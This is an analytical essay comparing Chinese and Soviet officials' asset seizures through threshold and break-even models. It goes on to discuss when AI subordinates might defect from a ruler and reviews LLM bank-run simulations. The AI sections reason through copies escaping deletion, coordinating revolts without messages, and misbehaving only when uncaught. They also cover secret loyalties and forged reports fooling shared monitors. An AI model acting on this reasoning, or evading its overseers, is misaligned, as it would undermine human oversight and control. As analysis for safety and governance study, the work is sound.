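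Beijing saw much less of what happened inside its own banks. Ding's *Systemic Irregularity and Spontaneous Property Transformation in the Chinese Financial System* (2000) collects 172 cases from 1984 to 1997 in which staff stole or secretly used bank money, 7.7 billion yuan in all. A branch manager in Inner Mongolia explained that seven months of theft had got past the regular inspections because the inspectors always announced their visits. He showed them clean accounts, then took them to expensive restaurants and got them drunk. When a large state investment company in Guangdong went into liquidation in 1998, its documents listed 36 subsidiaries, but investigators found 240.

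Ding's evidence counts against the claim that Beijing could monitor its officials well enough to catch thieves. It is consistent with a narrower claim, that the leadership could tell whether a province had paid its taxes and whether its economy was growing, even when it had no idea how honest the province's officials were.

### Would Beijing punish them?

Before a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in November 1993, the leadership moved or retired many provincial Party secretaries and governors, including the secretary of Jiangsu, the richest province. A secretary who moves to another province leaves behind the firms and allies that could have helped him defy Beijing. His colleagues also see that Beijing still decides who governs. But officials who expect to leave a post soon have less to lose by stealing, as the Komsomol's age limits showed. Rotation probably strengthens discipline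 only when an obedient official can expect a better post next.

Chinese law punished outright theft harshly. Ding reports that for most of the 1980s and 1990s, an official who embezzled 50,000 yuan or more faced over ten years in prison and, in very serious cases, death. Courts were still imposing death sentences for corruption long afterwards. In January 2021, according to Caixin Global's *Corrupt Bad Bank Chief Was Enemy Within, Watchdogs Say* (2021), a Tianjin court sentenced to death Lai Xiaomin, the former chairman of a state company that managed bad debts, for crimes that included taking a record 1.79 billion yuan in bribes. The size of the bribes suggests that he had operated for some time with little fear of punishment.

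The authorities were far more lenient with officials who acted as a group or claimed that they had only borrowed the money. In 1992 the managers of the central bank's Hebei branch secretly invested 100 million yuan in coastal property to pay for offices and staff housing. After the scheme was discovered, the government demoted the branch president.

Lin, Morck and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-Corruption Reforms and Shareholder Valuations*, found that Chinese share prices rose sharply in response to a 2012 reform that curbed extravagant spending by Party officials. Investors seem to have taken the reform seriously, since prices would hardly have moved if they had expected officials to ignore it. But this evidence concerns the leadership's reputation two decades after the period Solnick studied, and the reform dealt with banquets and gifts more than the seizure of firms.

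### Firms that an official could not take with him

Early Chinese reform mostly added new firms beside the old state enterprises, according to *Chinese Privatization* (2000). Many were township and village enterprises, which local governments owned and ran as businesses. Padgett traces them partly to Mao Zedong, whose campaigns had left China's state ownership unusually decentralised, which encouraged local Party officials to behave like entrepreneurs. Between 1985 and 1996 these enterprises' share of industrial output rose from about 15 to 28 per cent.

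Solnick argues that this arrangement suited local officials better than private ownership would have. Suppose a township factory earns 100,000 yuan a year because the Party secretary can obtain coal for it, lower its taxes and get its goods into the next county. A private owner without those powers would earn 30,000. If the secretary can draw 40,000 a year in bonuses, perks and jobs for relatives, he does better by staying in office than by owning the whole factory.

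Mixed ownership alone cannot explain the difference between the two countries, since Soviet cooperatives and small enterprises also mixed state property with private gain. Their managers also needed their posts, which gave them access to cheap inputs. But the value of a post came from different sources in the two countries. A Soviet director could expect to go on running his plant if his ministry disappeared, while a Chinese township secretary held his powers over taxes and supplies as a Party official and would have risked losing them if the Party fell.

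### Theft without a run

From the 1990s, Chinese officials stripped state assets on a scale arguably comparable to that in the Soviet Union. In *China's Crony Capitalism* (2016), the political scientist Minxin Pei blames reforms that, according to ChinaFile's summary of the book, decentralised control of public property without clarifying who owned it. Officials and businessmen then looted land, natural resources and state enterprises. *The Impact of Corruption on State Asset Sales* (Wang 2011) found that blocks of government shares in partly privatised companies sold for over 70 per cent less than the companies' traded shares, though some of that discount may reflect limits on reselling the blocks.

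Very few of these officials left their posts for business. Pei searched a Chinese database for reports of mayors and Party secretaries who had done so between 1994 and 2015, and found ten. A keyword search must have missed some, but even several times that number would be tiny for a country of China's size. He explains that officials had invested their working lives in Party careers, that private wealth was insecure without political power, and that leaving could look disloyal. Their relatives went into business instead, while the officials stayed in office and approved the deals.

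Pei examined fifty cases in which officials colluded with businessmen. The median official took 9.5 million yuan and lasted eight years before his arrest. If the risk was the same every year, the chance of arrest was about 8 per cent a year. It must have been lower for corrupt officials in general, since the sample contains only those who were caught. Forty-two of the fifty were promoted while committing their crimes, but this figure probably exaggerates how often corrupt officials rose, because cases involving senior officials are more likely to reach the newspapers.

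Like payments for escaping conscription, these bribes continue only if the state survives, so they are part of *L* in the break-even formula. For the Soviet official in the table's first row, adding bribes worth 10 to *L* raises the break-even belief from 0.13 to 0.46. Corruption can therefore make officials more attached to a regime even as it costs the regime money.

Ding's bank managers depended on the state in a similar way. About 90 per cent of the money in his 172 cases was "temporary misappropriation", in which staff used bank money for their own investments and intended, or claimed to intend, to return it. Under a 1988 law, an official who returned the money within three months generally committed no crime. A manager could take 10 million yuan, earn 20 per cent on shares in ten weeks, return the 10 million and keep 2 million. If the shares fell, the bank bore the loss. He could repeat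 this only as long as the bank had deposits and the state backed it.

Ding guesses that staff across the financial sector misappropriated 40 to 50 billion yuan in this way from 1988 to 1997. He suggests that they stole up to 14.5 billion outright, although his figures for the separate parts of the decade add up to only 6.4 billion.

One bank employee's theft seems to have encouraged the next. An investigation in Nanjing found that 144 people in the city's financial system had used bank money to trade futures. A manager in Shanghai who had taken 10 million yuan said, "I just did what others had been doing every day." She was describing the imitation that threshold models predict. The practice spread but did not cause a run, because these employees wanted the state banks to survive.

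The scale of theft is therefore a poor guide to how much danger a regime is in. This also weakens the argument that seizures alone destroyed the Soviet centre. Seizures seem most dangerous when officials can keep what they have taken after the centre falls, or when they already expect it to fall.

Sun, Bachman and colleagues (2017) debated in *Minxin Pei's China's Crony Capitalism* whether the theft was nevertheless destroying the Party, as Pei believes. David Bachman noted that corrupt officials still responded to Beijing's incentives. For example, Mu Suixin, a mayor of Shenyang who fell in a bribery scandal in 2001, had won attention for his work on the city's unemployment. Bachman also noted that Pei's 260 cases cover 25 years, a long time for the last stage of a regime's decay. Howson, another reviewer, criticised Pei for drawing the cases largely from state media, which report the corruption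 that the Party chooses to expose. Pei may still be right that theft slowly weakens the Party, but that would be a different process from a run.

### Other differences between the two countries

Both countries let enterprises sell part of their output at market prices while the rest went to the state at fixed prices. In *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, Guriev explains why this worked only in China. Suppose a plant must deliver 80 lathes at 1,000 roubles each and may sell another 20 at 3,000, earning 140,000 in total. Its inputs cost 90,000 at fixed prices and 270,000 at market prices. If its suppliers deliver as planned, the plant can too, and still make a profit. If the director expects them to sell elsewhere, he expects to pay market prices, which he can cover only by selling all 100 lathes on the market for 300,000. Whether each director obeys therefore depends on whether he believes the state will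 make the others obey. This supports Solnick's emphasis on reputation, but it also means that a small initial difference in confidence could have produced very different results.

China's economy was also growing much faster than the Soviet Union's. Guriev puts growth in income per head at 6 per cent a year in China in the early 1980s, against less than 1 per cent in the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1989. If an official's pay grows by a share *g* each year, Harrison's formula for the value of a career becomes *w* / (1 − δ(1 + *g*)). With δ = 0.9, a career is worth about 11 annual salaries when pay grows by 1 per cent and almost 22 when it grows by 6 per cent. Rapid growth could have kept officials loyal even if none of Solnick's three reasons applied, although growth may have depended on the hierarchy staying intact.

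Heavy industry made up a far smaller part of China's economy than of the Soviet Union's, and Beijing kept central control of it. Chinese reformers could leave the large plants alone while new firms grew up around them. Soviet reformers could not do the same, because large plants made up most of the economy they had to reform.

Soviet officials also had other authorities to turn to. The fifteen republics had their own governments, and Guriev writes that their leaders pressed harder for independence once they realised Moscow might lack the money to maintain existing arrangements. A plant director could shift his allegiance from Moscow to the republic where his plant stood. Chinese provinces had strong governments too, but local officials had no comparable set of would-be national states to protect them from Beijing.

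In June 1989 the Chinese government sent troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Gorbachev's government used force in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius but never against the crowds in Moscow. Guriev thinks that Beijing's ability to suppress protest gave it more power over the elite as well as the public. The killings showed that the leaders would go to extremes to stay in power, even though they were not a punishment for taking state assets. An official who had begun to doubt the regime's future therefore had reason to lower his estimate of *x*, the probability of its fall.

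Padgett warns against drawing a general rule about reform from a "sample of two". The warning applies here too, since any of these differences could explain the result, alone or with the others. Solnick's explanation fits China, but so would one based on growth or the absence of republics.

### Poland and Hungary

Officials in Poland and Hungary also took control of state firms before their governments had privatization programmes. Solnick notes that this so obviously benefited the ruling class that people called it "nomenklatura privatization". Communist rule ended in both countries in 1989 and 1990, but both states survived. Neither contained anything like the Soviet republics, so officials who abandoned the Party were usually still under the same national government. Both regimes had also relied on Soviet power to enforce their rule, and they lost that support under Gorbachev. These cases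 suggest that officials can seize state assets without breaking up the country, though they cannot show how much the seizures contributed to the end of Communist rule.

### Ways to stop a run

Credible punishment is the most direct remedy, but it also frightens officials who have done nothing wrong. *Anti-Corruption Campaign, Stereotyping, and the Resurgence of the SOEs* presents evidence from China's residential land market that the recent campaign deterred officials from dealing with private firms because such deals looked corrupt, and that state enterprises gained as a result. Solnick saw a danger in the early 1990s that a campaign might also convince officials that their property would be safer if they left office. Pei's ten departures suggest that this seldom happened. Punishment can also fail publicly. Solnick thought that after 1992, Russia's war in Chechnya may have shown other regions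 how much retaliation hurt Moscow.

A ruler can instead give officials who stay a secure share of the profits, as China's township enterprises did. This is expensive for the public when the share consists of bribes and cheap state property. It also works only while officials believe that the ruler will remain in power to honour the arrangement, so it weakens when his survival is in doubt, which is when he most needs them to stay.

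Assets that nobody can carry off are protected even from disloyal officials. Chinese banks tried to protect money in a similar way by requiring a special cheque, the bank's seal and a secret code for any transfer between branches, and their rules gave each item to a different employee. If one employee in ten were willing to steal, and thieves could not choose their partners, only one transfer in a thousand would be at risk. In three of Ding's cases, however, staff conspired with one another or stole the items they lacked, and took 76 million yuan. Money can also be moved abroad. In a separate study, *Informal Privatization Through Internationalization*, Ding (2000) found that well-placed officials and their relatives were turning state property into private wealth through Chinese companies abroad. Stricter controls would have made this harder, but they would also have slowed the honest transfers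 on which trade depended.

The last remedy is to suspend withdrawals, and Deng came close to it in 1988. That August the leadership announced that it would soon free all prices. According to Tooze's *How China Avoided Soviet-Style Collapse*, people rushed to buy goods and withdraw their savings. Deng halted the reform at once. Inflation still reached an annual rate of 28 per cent in April 1989, and only a sharp cut in spending and credit brought it almost to zero by mid-1990. The episode humiliated Zhao Ziyang, the reform's main sponsor, and the protests of 1989 followed within months. Deng could call off the price reform because most of it had not yet taken effect, whereas by 1990 Gorbachev could no longer call off his own reforms.

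## Would AI subordinates have reason to run?

Chinese officials stole on a large scale without starting a run, largely because their gains depended on the state they stole from. An AI subordinate, meaning an AI system that does delegated work for a human or AI ruler, might likewise misuse what it controls without wanting its ruler to fall.

No country yet has an AI ruler or an administration of AI systems, so the claims below about how such systems would behave rest on argument alone, and the figures are invented. In this section, an AI system "wants" something if it reliably chooses actions it predicts will bring that thing about.

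### What a run requires

The Soviet and Chinese cases suggest four premises.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The subordinate controls something that keeps its value after the centre falls | It stays loyal until the centre's fall is almost certain |
| It wants that thing for its own ends | It has no reason to take it |
| It gains more from defecting when others defect | Thefts may occur, but one does not lead to the next |
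| It is unsure what the others will do and how strong the centre is | All stay or all leave, with no gradual spread |

A Soviet factory director in 1990 met all four conditions. Whether an AI system meets the first depends mainly on its job. A system that runs a power station controls something any later government would need, while one that issues the ruler's permits controls nothing once the permits are worthless. A system may also depend on the ruler for the computers it runs on, and would then have to secure those before anything else was of use to it.

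### Copies that share one goal

Software that has a goal can be copied. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. A ruler could test such a program in staged situations, inspect its software for signs of disloyalty and save the version that passed. Copies of that version could then staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short time, so its values would have little time to change. Shulman offers no data for this, but the reasoning extends to any AI system that operators can copy with its motives intact.

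Suppose the AI copies all want to prevent as many deaths from disease as possible, no matter who prevents them. A copy that controls one hospital's budget gains nothing by hiding money from the copy at another hospital, because the other would spend it on the same goal. The second premise is then false, so the copies have no motive to grab money from each other.

The copies could still break away from a centre that they thought had abandoned the goal. Let *y* be the probability that it has. Suppose a copy controls a hospital budget. If the copy stays loyal, the budget prevents 12 deaths when the centre is faithful and none when it has abandoned the goal. If the copy breaks away, the budget prevents 10 deaths in either case, but breaking away from a faithful centre also disrupts other hospitals and causes 8 deaths. The expected net number of deaths prevented is therefore 12(1 − *y*) for staying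 loyal and 10 − 8(1 − *y*) for breaking away. These are equal when *y* = 0.5.

The payoffs and the break-even belief are the same as those of the Soviet official before the reforms. But his decision depended on whether he thought the centre would survive, whereas the copy's depends on whether it thinks the centre deserves to. A fine would not deter the copy unless paying it led to deaths, and an offer of personal wealth would not keep it loyal. To keep its loyalty, the centre would have to show that it still served the goal.

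One copy's departure could also persuade others, but only if it had seen something they had not, because copies that have read the same records should already have reached the same conclusion. For example, if a copy working in the treasury left after finding that the centre had been diverting medical funds, its departure would be strong evidence to the others. They would know how it reasons and that it has no selfish motive to mislead them, which human officials rarely know about a colleague.

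### Copies that each want something for themselves

Copies of an AI can have the same motives without sharing a goal. If each copy wants its own survival, for example, they compete for the same computers.

Regular replacement keeps selfless copies loyal but makes selfish ones dangerous. A selfish copy due for deletion that evening has even less future income to lose than a Komsomol secretary near the age limit, and the threat of deletion hardly deters it. Shulman accepts that self-concerned copies would prefer to escape. The ruler could promise long lives to copies that obeyed, but would then give up the frequent resets meant to stop their values from changing.

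Whether an AI copy has reason to run depends largely on what it counts as itself. Someone who thinks that a similar enough successor is as good as personal survival may regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that he dies. But Shulman notes that this question concerns a person's successor, not another copy running at the same time.

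He also gives a reason why selfishness might not last. Suppose an original will be split into two copies and cares equally about both. She will do better by her own standards if the copies care about each other than if they fight, so she has reason to undergo training before she is copied that will make them care about each other. This reasoning applies to an original who thinks of both copies as her future selves, but not to one who cares about only one of them.

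### Systems with different goals

A ruler might instead use systems from several developers, each with goals of its own. All four premises could then hold, but the third might also work in reverse.

An AI system that runs the electricity grid and has the payoffs of the Soviet official after the reforms (loyalty 12, asset 14, fine 4) has the same break-even belief of about 13 per cent. If there is an even chance that a second system, which runs the army, would seize the grid once the centre had gone, the break-even belief rises to 22 per cent. If the army system would certainly seize it, the grid system never gains by defecting, because only the centre protects its position. News that the army system had defected might then make the grid system more loyal, at least while the centre still had a chance of winning.

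Disagreement among subordinates can therefore protect a ruler, much as rivalries between ministries did in Moscow. It also makes their loyalty hard to judge. In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes systems that learn from a score, or reward, for the results of their actions. If people catch such a system misbehaving and give it a low score, it may learn to behave well, or it may equally learn to misbehave only when nobody will be able to lower the score afterwards. Christiano doesn't know which it would learn.

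Christiano thinks it fairly likely that people would not see a steady progression from small offences to large ones, since a system that gets caught in a half-measure has made a mistake by its own standards. If so, a clean record would be weak evidence of loyalty. Soviet directors traded unofficially for decades before they took control of their plants, so Moscow had some idea of what they were willing to do. AI systems of this kind might give less warning, although Christiano also expects clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem is real.

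### Human officials under an AI ruler

Human officials who served an AI ruler would want things for themselves, as Soviet officials did, and a warehouse or a bank would keep its value for them if the ruler fell. The ruler might watch them much more closely. Shulman imagines one monitoring copy for every resident, which would make the hidden cooperative and the drunken inspection hard to arrange. But a new AI ruler would have no record of punishing defectors, so officials might test it, as Soviet strikers tested Gorbachev's government in 1989.

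The ruler's ability to replace its officials would weaken their loyalty before it made their loyalty unnecessary. In Harrison's formula, an honest career is worth ten annual salaries to an official who values next year's pay at nine tenths of this year's. If there is also a 30 per cent chance each year that an AI system will take his job, the sum becomes

*w* / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 2.7*w*.

The official now has reason to take anything worth more than 2.7 salaries, and he still has access to it. A ruler could reduce this danger by replacing officials without notice, or by promising them pensions they believed they would receive. The danger would be greatest during a long, public transition.

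Once the transition to AI subordinates was over, a run by human officials would no longer matter much. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, and that AI systems loyal to one leader could remove this need. Whatever their reasons, soldiers held back during the coup attempt of August 1991, but machines built to obey the plotters might have carried out their orders.

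The same researchers warned that a developer could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others use. A ruler who relied on such systems would have subordinates that already served someone else, and he would have dismissed many of the people who could have checked on them. Replacing officials with AI removes one group that might run, but it makes the ruler more dependent on the AI systems not running.

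### A hundred identical agents

Copies of one program would probably differ from human officials both in whether they wanted a run and in how it spread. In Granovetter's model of a crowd, each person joins once enough others have, and small differences between these thresholds let one person set off everyone else, but the copies may all have the same threshold.

Suppose there are 100 identical agents, each of which will defect once 30 others have. An outside event, such as a sabotaged update, makes some of them defect regardless of their threshold. If it affects 29, the remaining 71 stay because each sees fewer than 30 defectors. If it affects 30, the other 70 all defect at the next opportunity.

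A mixed group can have nearly the same average threshold, 30.5, if two agents have a threshold of 6, two have a threshold of 7, and so on up to 55. In this example, the outside event affects the agents with the highest thresholds.

| Agents that the event makes defect | Final total, identical agents | Final total, mixed agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 100, after six rounds |
| 29 | 29 | 100, after two rounds |
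| 30 | 100, after one round | 100, after two rounds |

The identical group withstands a shock almost five times as large as the one that destroys the mixed group. But the mixed group collapses more slowly. After the first 6 defections, the total rises to 8, 12, 20, 36, 68 and finally 100, so the centre has several chances to notice and respond. With identical agents, either no one follows the first defectors or everyone does at once. A ruler who had watched 29 agents defect without any others following could easily conclude that the remaining 71 were reliable.

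Differences between agents can also stop a cascade partway, if enough agents have thresholds that the run never reaches. In a group of identical agents, no one would hold out once the run reached their shared threshold. The group's stability also depends on that threshold staying at 30, and anything that lowers it for one agent will probably lower it for all. If they all learned at the same moment that the ruler planned to delete them, the threshold might fall to zero, and they would all defect without waiting for anyone else to go first.

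### Choosing for all the copies at once

Identical agents might decide without waiting to see what the others do. A copy that knows the others have the same program and information can predict that they will make the same decision it does. It may therefore treat its choice as a choice for all of them and compare only the outcomes in which they all act the same way.

With the original Soviet figures, this reasoning prevents panic. Everyone receives 12 if all stay loyal and the centre survives, and 10 if all take their assets and the centre falls. An ordinary official may defect for fear of being left with nothing after the others defect. A copy that expects the other copies to choose as it does can rule out that outcome, so it stays loyal because 12 is better than 10.

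Loyalty can be the better choice even if the copies don't always choose alike. Suppose the others all choose as the copy does with probability *c*, and otherwise all do the opposite. Loyalty is worth 12*c* on average. Defection is worth 10*c* + 2(1 − *c*), because a copy that defects alone keeps an asset worth 10 and pays a fine of 8. Loyalty is therefore better whenever *c* is above one half.

But if the asset is worth 14, the same reasoning leads the copies to revolt, because each receives 14 if they all defect and 12 if they all stay. Human officials might wait for one another indefinitely, but copies that link their choices could all defect at once without a leader, a signal or any messages between them. A ruler would therefore want subordinates that reason this way when they have little to gain from its fall, and fear them when they have a lot to gain.

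The main objection is that one copy's decision may predict what the others do without causing it. When one copy deliberates, the other 99 may already have decided. If they have chosen loyalty, a copy that defects will get 14 − 8 = 6 instead of 12. Causal decision theorists, who hold that an agent should consider only what its action causes, therefore disregard this correlation. Evidential decision theorists reply that an agent should choose the action it would be most glad to learn it had taken. A copy that learned it had defected would expect the others to have defected too.

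A practical objection also applies under either theory. Copies stop being identical once they start work. A copy guarding an arsenal and a copy keeping hospital records see different things and have different amounts to lose. A ruler could widen these differences by giving them conflicting information. The more their circumstances diverge, the less a copy can infer from its own decision about what the others will do.

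### The case for a regime that lasts

Several writers think that AI could make a regime far more durable than any human government has been. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls succession at the top of the hierarchy the key to a regime's longevity. He points out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died. A regime that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn from them, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan therefore sees the greatest dangers in technology that solves the succession problem and in movement towards world government, which would remove the competitors.

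80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports Caplan's guess that there is a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. An AI ruler that never aged would not need a successor. But the Soviet run began among branch secretaries and factory directors, and an immortal ruler can lose subordinates at that level as easily as a mortal one.

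His chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) argues that totalitarian governments used far more brutality than they needed to stay in power, because they were trying to turn people with normal selfish concerns into willing servants. They largely failed. A ruler who could build servants to order might succeed without the brutality, and the second premise of a run would then be false from the start.

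In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) considers a world with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which he calls a singleton. He thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. His argument depends mostly on that condition. Bostrom defines a singleton partly by its ability to prevent threats to its supremacy, so an authority that fell to a run by its subordinates would not have been a singleton for long, even if its control had looked complete.

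A singleton would still have an advantage over Moscow, because no other government would exist to recognise a defector's property or shelter him. Soviet directors could transfer their loyalty to a republic, and Chinese officials could move money abroad. Defectors from a singleton would have to bring down the centre or create a new authority themselves, which should raise their thresholds for defecting. Bostrom treats the absence of other governments as a danger to everyone else, since none could invade a bad singleton, take in its refugees or show its people a better example.

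*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case for stability. It argues that advanced AI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift from their goals because people forget or reinterpret them, and because people die. An AI institution could store its goals as digital data, keep many copies and correct any corrupted ones. It could also restore an early version of an AI system and ask it to settle disputes about what the goals meant. The claim leaves open whether anyone will build such an institution.

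Shulman's earlier paper also suggests how separate groups could overcome mistrust. Two nations, each run by copies of a different program, would form joint inspection teams that included copies of both. The teams would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering, and each member could independently raise the alarm. They could send only short, public messages, to stop them using codes, and the operators would regularly return them to a saved state. Arrangements like these weaken the fourth premise, because subordinates who can verify one another's behaviour have to guess less about it.

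### Drift, shared errors and speed

Resetting a copy keeps its values fixed but also erases what it has learned. For longer jobs, Shulman proposes saving a new version after the copy has acquired the knowledge it needs. Its goals could also change with each new version. If an administrator's program has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring a different goal at each monthly save, and nobody detects the change, it has a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, chance of still having its original goal after five years. Copies of the original version could act as inspectors and catch many of these changes, but they would have to understand a job they had never done.

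Competition makes the problem worse. Shulman expects rival groups to adopt alterations that raise productivity, even at some risk of insanity or changed values, because groups that refuse will fall behind. A singleton would escape that pressure, so goal drift seems most dangerous while a ruler is still competing for power. Fixed goals also have a drawback for the ruler, because subordinates that keep their original goals will still judge the ruler by them decades later. If the ruler has honestly changed its mind, it may seem to them to have abandoned the goal.

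Copies may also make the same mistakes. In Macy and Evtushenko's mixed groups, an error rate of about 3 per cent was enough to restart stalled cascades. If 100 identical agents with a threshold of 30 make independent errors at that rate, the chance that 30 or more err in the same round is less than one in a billion billion. If one fault causes every error, so that all the agents err together or none does, the chance is 3 per cent.

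Dung and Mai raise this problem for AI safety in general. Developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection in case one fails, but the extra layers add little if they all tend to fail under the same conditions. Christiano expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, which would make failures shared by monitors and workers especially serious. A forged report that the centre had abandoned its goal might convince the hospital copy, the copy sent to restrain it and the copy that audits them both. Monitors built on a different design would probably be harder to fool with the same forgery, but they might also have different goals, in which case the ruler would again have to manage subordinates who disagreed.

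The Soviet run took about four years, partly because officials learned of one another's schemes slowly and needed time to set up their own. AI subordinates could exchange evidence and move money in seconds. The mixed group collapsed in six rounds, which would take half a year if each round lasted a month, but less than a minute if each lasted a few seconds. Speed favours the run if the centre has to wait for a human decision before responding. Otherwise, the centre could also act quickly and refute a false rumour before it spread.

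Restricting communication, as Shulman's inspection teams would, makes it harder for subordinates to plan a defection together. But if every message is public, each agent knows that all the others have read it. News that everyone knows the others have seen is the most likely to start a run, as it is among bank depositors.

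## What do experiments with AI agents show about runs?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI subordinates would abandon a ruler. The closest experiments gave language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, control of money in a simulated bank or fund and let them decide whether to withdraw it.

### A simulated Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw more than 40 billion dollars from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and the bank failed. Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated the episode in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*. The simulation included Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic (which failed that May) and a healthier regional bank, each with 50 depositors. One of OpenAI's smaller models, gpt-4.1-mini, made every depositor's decisions.

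The simulation ran for 50 rounds of about four hours each. In each round, a depositor saw the bank's cash, assets and deposits, and an index of how likely the bank was to fail. The depositor also saw the share of depositors who had just withdrawn and posts from others in its network. It then either withdrew everything or left its money in, and could write a post. The simulation closed a bank once withdrawals passed a set share of deposits.

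| Bank | Uninsured depositors (per cent) | Closed once withdrawals pass (per cent) | Withdrawn (per cent) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | 93 | 25 | 30 | Failed |
| First Republic | 68 | 35 | 40 | Failed |
| Regional bank | 40 | 40 | 6 | Survived |

Rajan and Ruaño report that 81.3 per cent of uninsured depositors withdrew, against 34.5 per cent of insured ones. A higher rate among uninsured depositors makes sense, since they had more to lose. But at those rates, Silicon Valley Bank, with its mix of depositors, would have lost about 78 per cent of its deposits, not the 30 per cent in the table. The rates may include requests that the bank never paid, because the simulation processed withdrawals of at most 10 per cent of deposits per round and dropped the rest.

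The setup also determined much of the result. Silicon Valley Bank's failure index rose on a fixed schedule, and bad news reached the regional bank with a fifth of the strength it had at First Republic. The instructions told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if their contacts were worried or if many people had withdrawn in the last round, which is close to telling them to follow a threshold. First Republic's failure is more informative, but the figures in the table come from a single run of the simulation.

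To study how the trouble spread, Rajan and Ruaño ran 4,900 more simulations, varying how many customers the banks shared, how closely depositors were connected, and how strongly news about one bank affected another. First Republic never failed with all three channels switched off. It failed in 1 run out of 20 with only news or only connections, in 4 with only shared customers, in 13 with shared customers and connections, and in 17 with all three.

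They conclude that First Republic's tipping point is a news setting of about 0.10, below which the bank usually survives. But with the other two channels at full strength, it failed in 13 of 20 simulations even when that setting was zero. Replacing the language model with a simple formula produced the same tipping point, so the contagion seems to come from how the simulation connects the banks, not from anything particular to AI.

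Rajan and Ruaño's comparison with theory contains a mistake. Diamond and Dybvig's model allows for withdrawals of either 24 or 100 per cent at Silicon Valley Bank, which lost about 24 per cent in a day. Rajan and Ruaño write that a global game predicts more than 99 per cent, which would place their 30 per cent between the two theories. But in their version of the global game, depositors run only if they estimate that the bank could recover less than 25 cents per dollar of deposits. Rajan and Ruaño put the true figure at 93 cents and the typical error in depositors' estimates at no more than 5 cents, so the formula predicts withdrawals close to zero.

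### Seven newer models

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven models that were current in September 2026. Each simulated bank had 15 depositors, all copies of the same model, and total deposits of 15. Withdrawing paid 1 per unit, while waiting until the end of the twelfth round paid 1.114 if the bank survived. Depositors did not know how many rounds there would be. They could see the bank's accounts as of the previous round, but could not communicate or see what any other depositor had done.

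The bank was solvent if most depositors waited. It held 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which would pay 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if sold early. Once the cash was gone, the bank had to sell assets to cover each unit withdrawn. Those assets would later have paid 1.131 / 0.85 = 1.331, while the withdrawal cancelled a debt of only 1.114. These losses made the bank insolvent after withdrawals of 8.48, or 57 per cent of deposits. A depositor still waiting then would get about 0.84, so a depositor gained by withdrawing if it estimated the chance of failure at above roughly 40 per cent.

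Without any arrangement to hold depositors together, 27 of the 35 banks failed. Fu and colleagues then tried three arrangements:

- The bank could offer payments to depositors who promised to stay. It owed the money only if it survived.
- The bank could ask depositors to sign an unpaid agreement, which they could leave with one round's notice.
- Depositors could form a coalition of their own. Members saw one another's balances, could vote to publish the total, and had to go through a three-round procedure to leave.

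The table gives the number of banks that survived, out of five for each model.

| Model | No arrangement | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
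| Total (of 35) | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |

Payment worked worst, partly because the promised sums counted as debts and brought the bank closer to insolvency. The bank therefore made few offers, and depositors committed less money than they did without payment. The results for the agreement and the coalition differed by only one bank.

In a second game, eight creditors had lent to a borrower whose debts fell due before its assets matured. Only 6 of 35 borrowers survived without an arrangement, compared with 18 with paid promises, 22 with the agreement and 20 with the coalition. DeepSeek's model had saved every bank in the first game but lost every borrower when there was no arrangement, so a model's steadiness in one kind of run evidently does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

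In a third game, 15 backers could fund a project that needed 14 of them. Backers got their money back if the project never started, so hesitation did little damage. Without any arrangement, 27 of 35 projects went ahead. Paid promises raised this to 34, and each of the other arrangements raised it to 30.

Changing the finances made little difference to the bank runs. Fu and colleagues repeated them with four of the models. Without an arrangement, only 3 of 20 banks survived even when assets paid more and banks held more cash, and none survived when assets paid less and sold for less. In the latter case, the coalition still saved 15 of 20.

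### Was it panic?

The design probably exaggerates how readily these models panic. Depositors reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software then drew the action at random. A depositor that reports 7 per cent every round seems likely to stay, but has a 58 per cent chance of leaving at some point in 12 rounds. If all 15 did this, withdrawals would average 8.7, enough to make the bank fail even though no depositor had become more worried. Fu and colleagues have not yet run a version in which depositors choose the action themselves. The average reported probability did rise towards 53 per cent in the games without an arrangement, so repeated draws at a constant low probability cannot account for all the failures.

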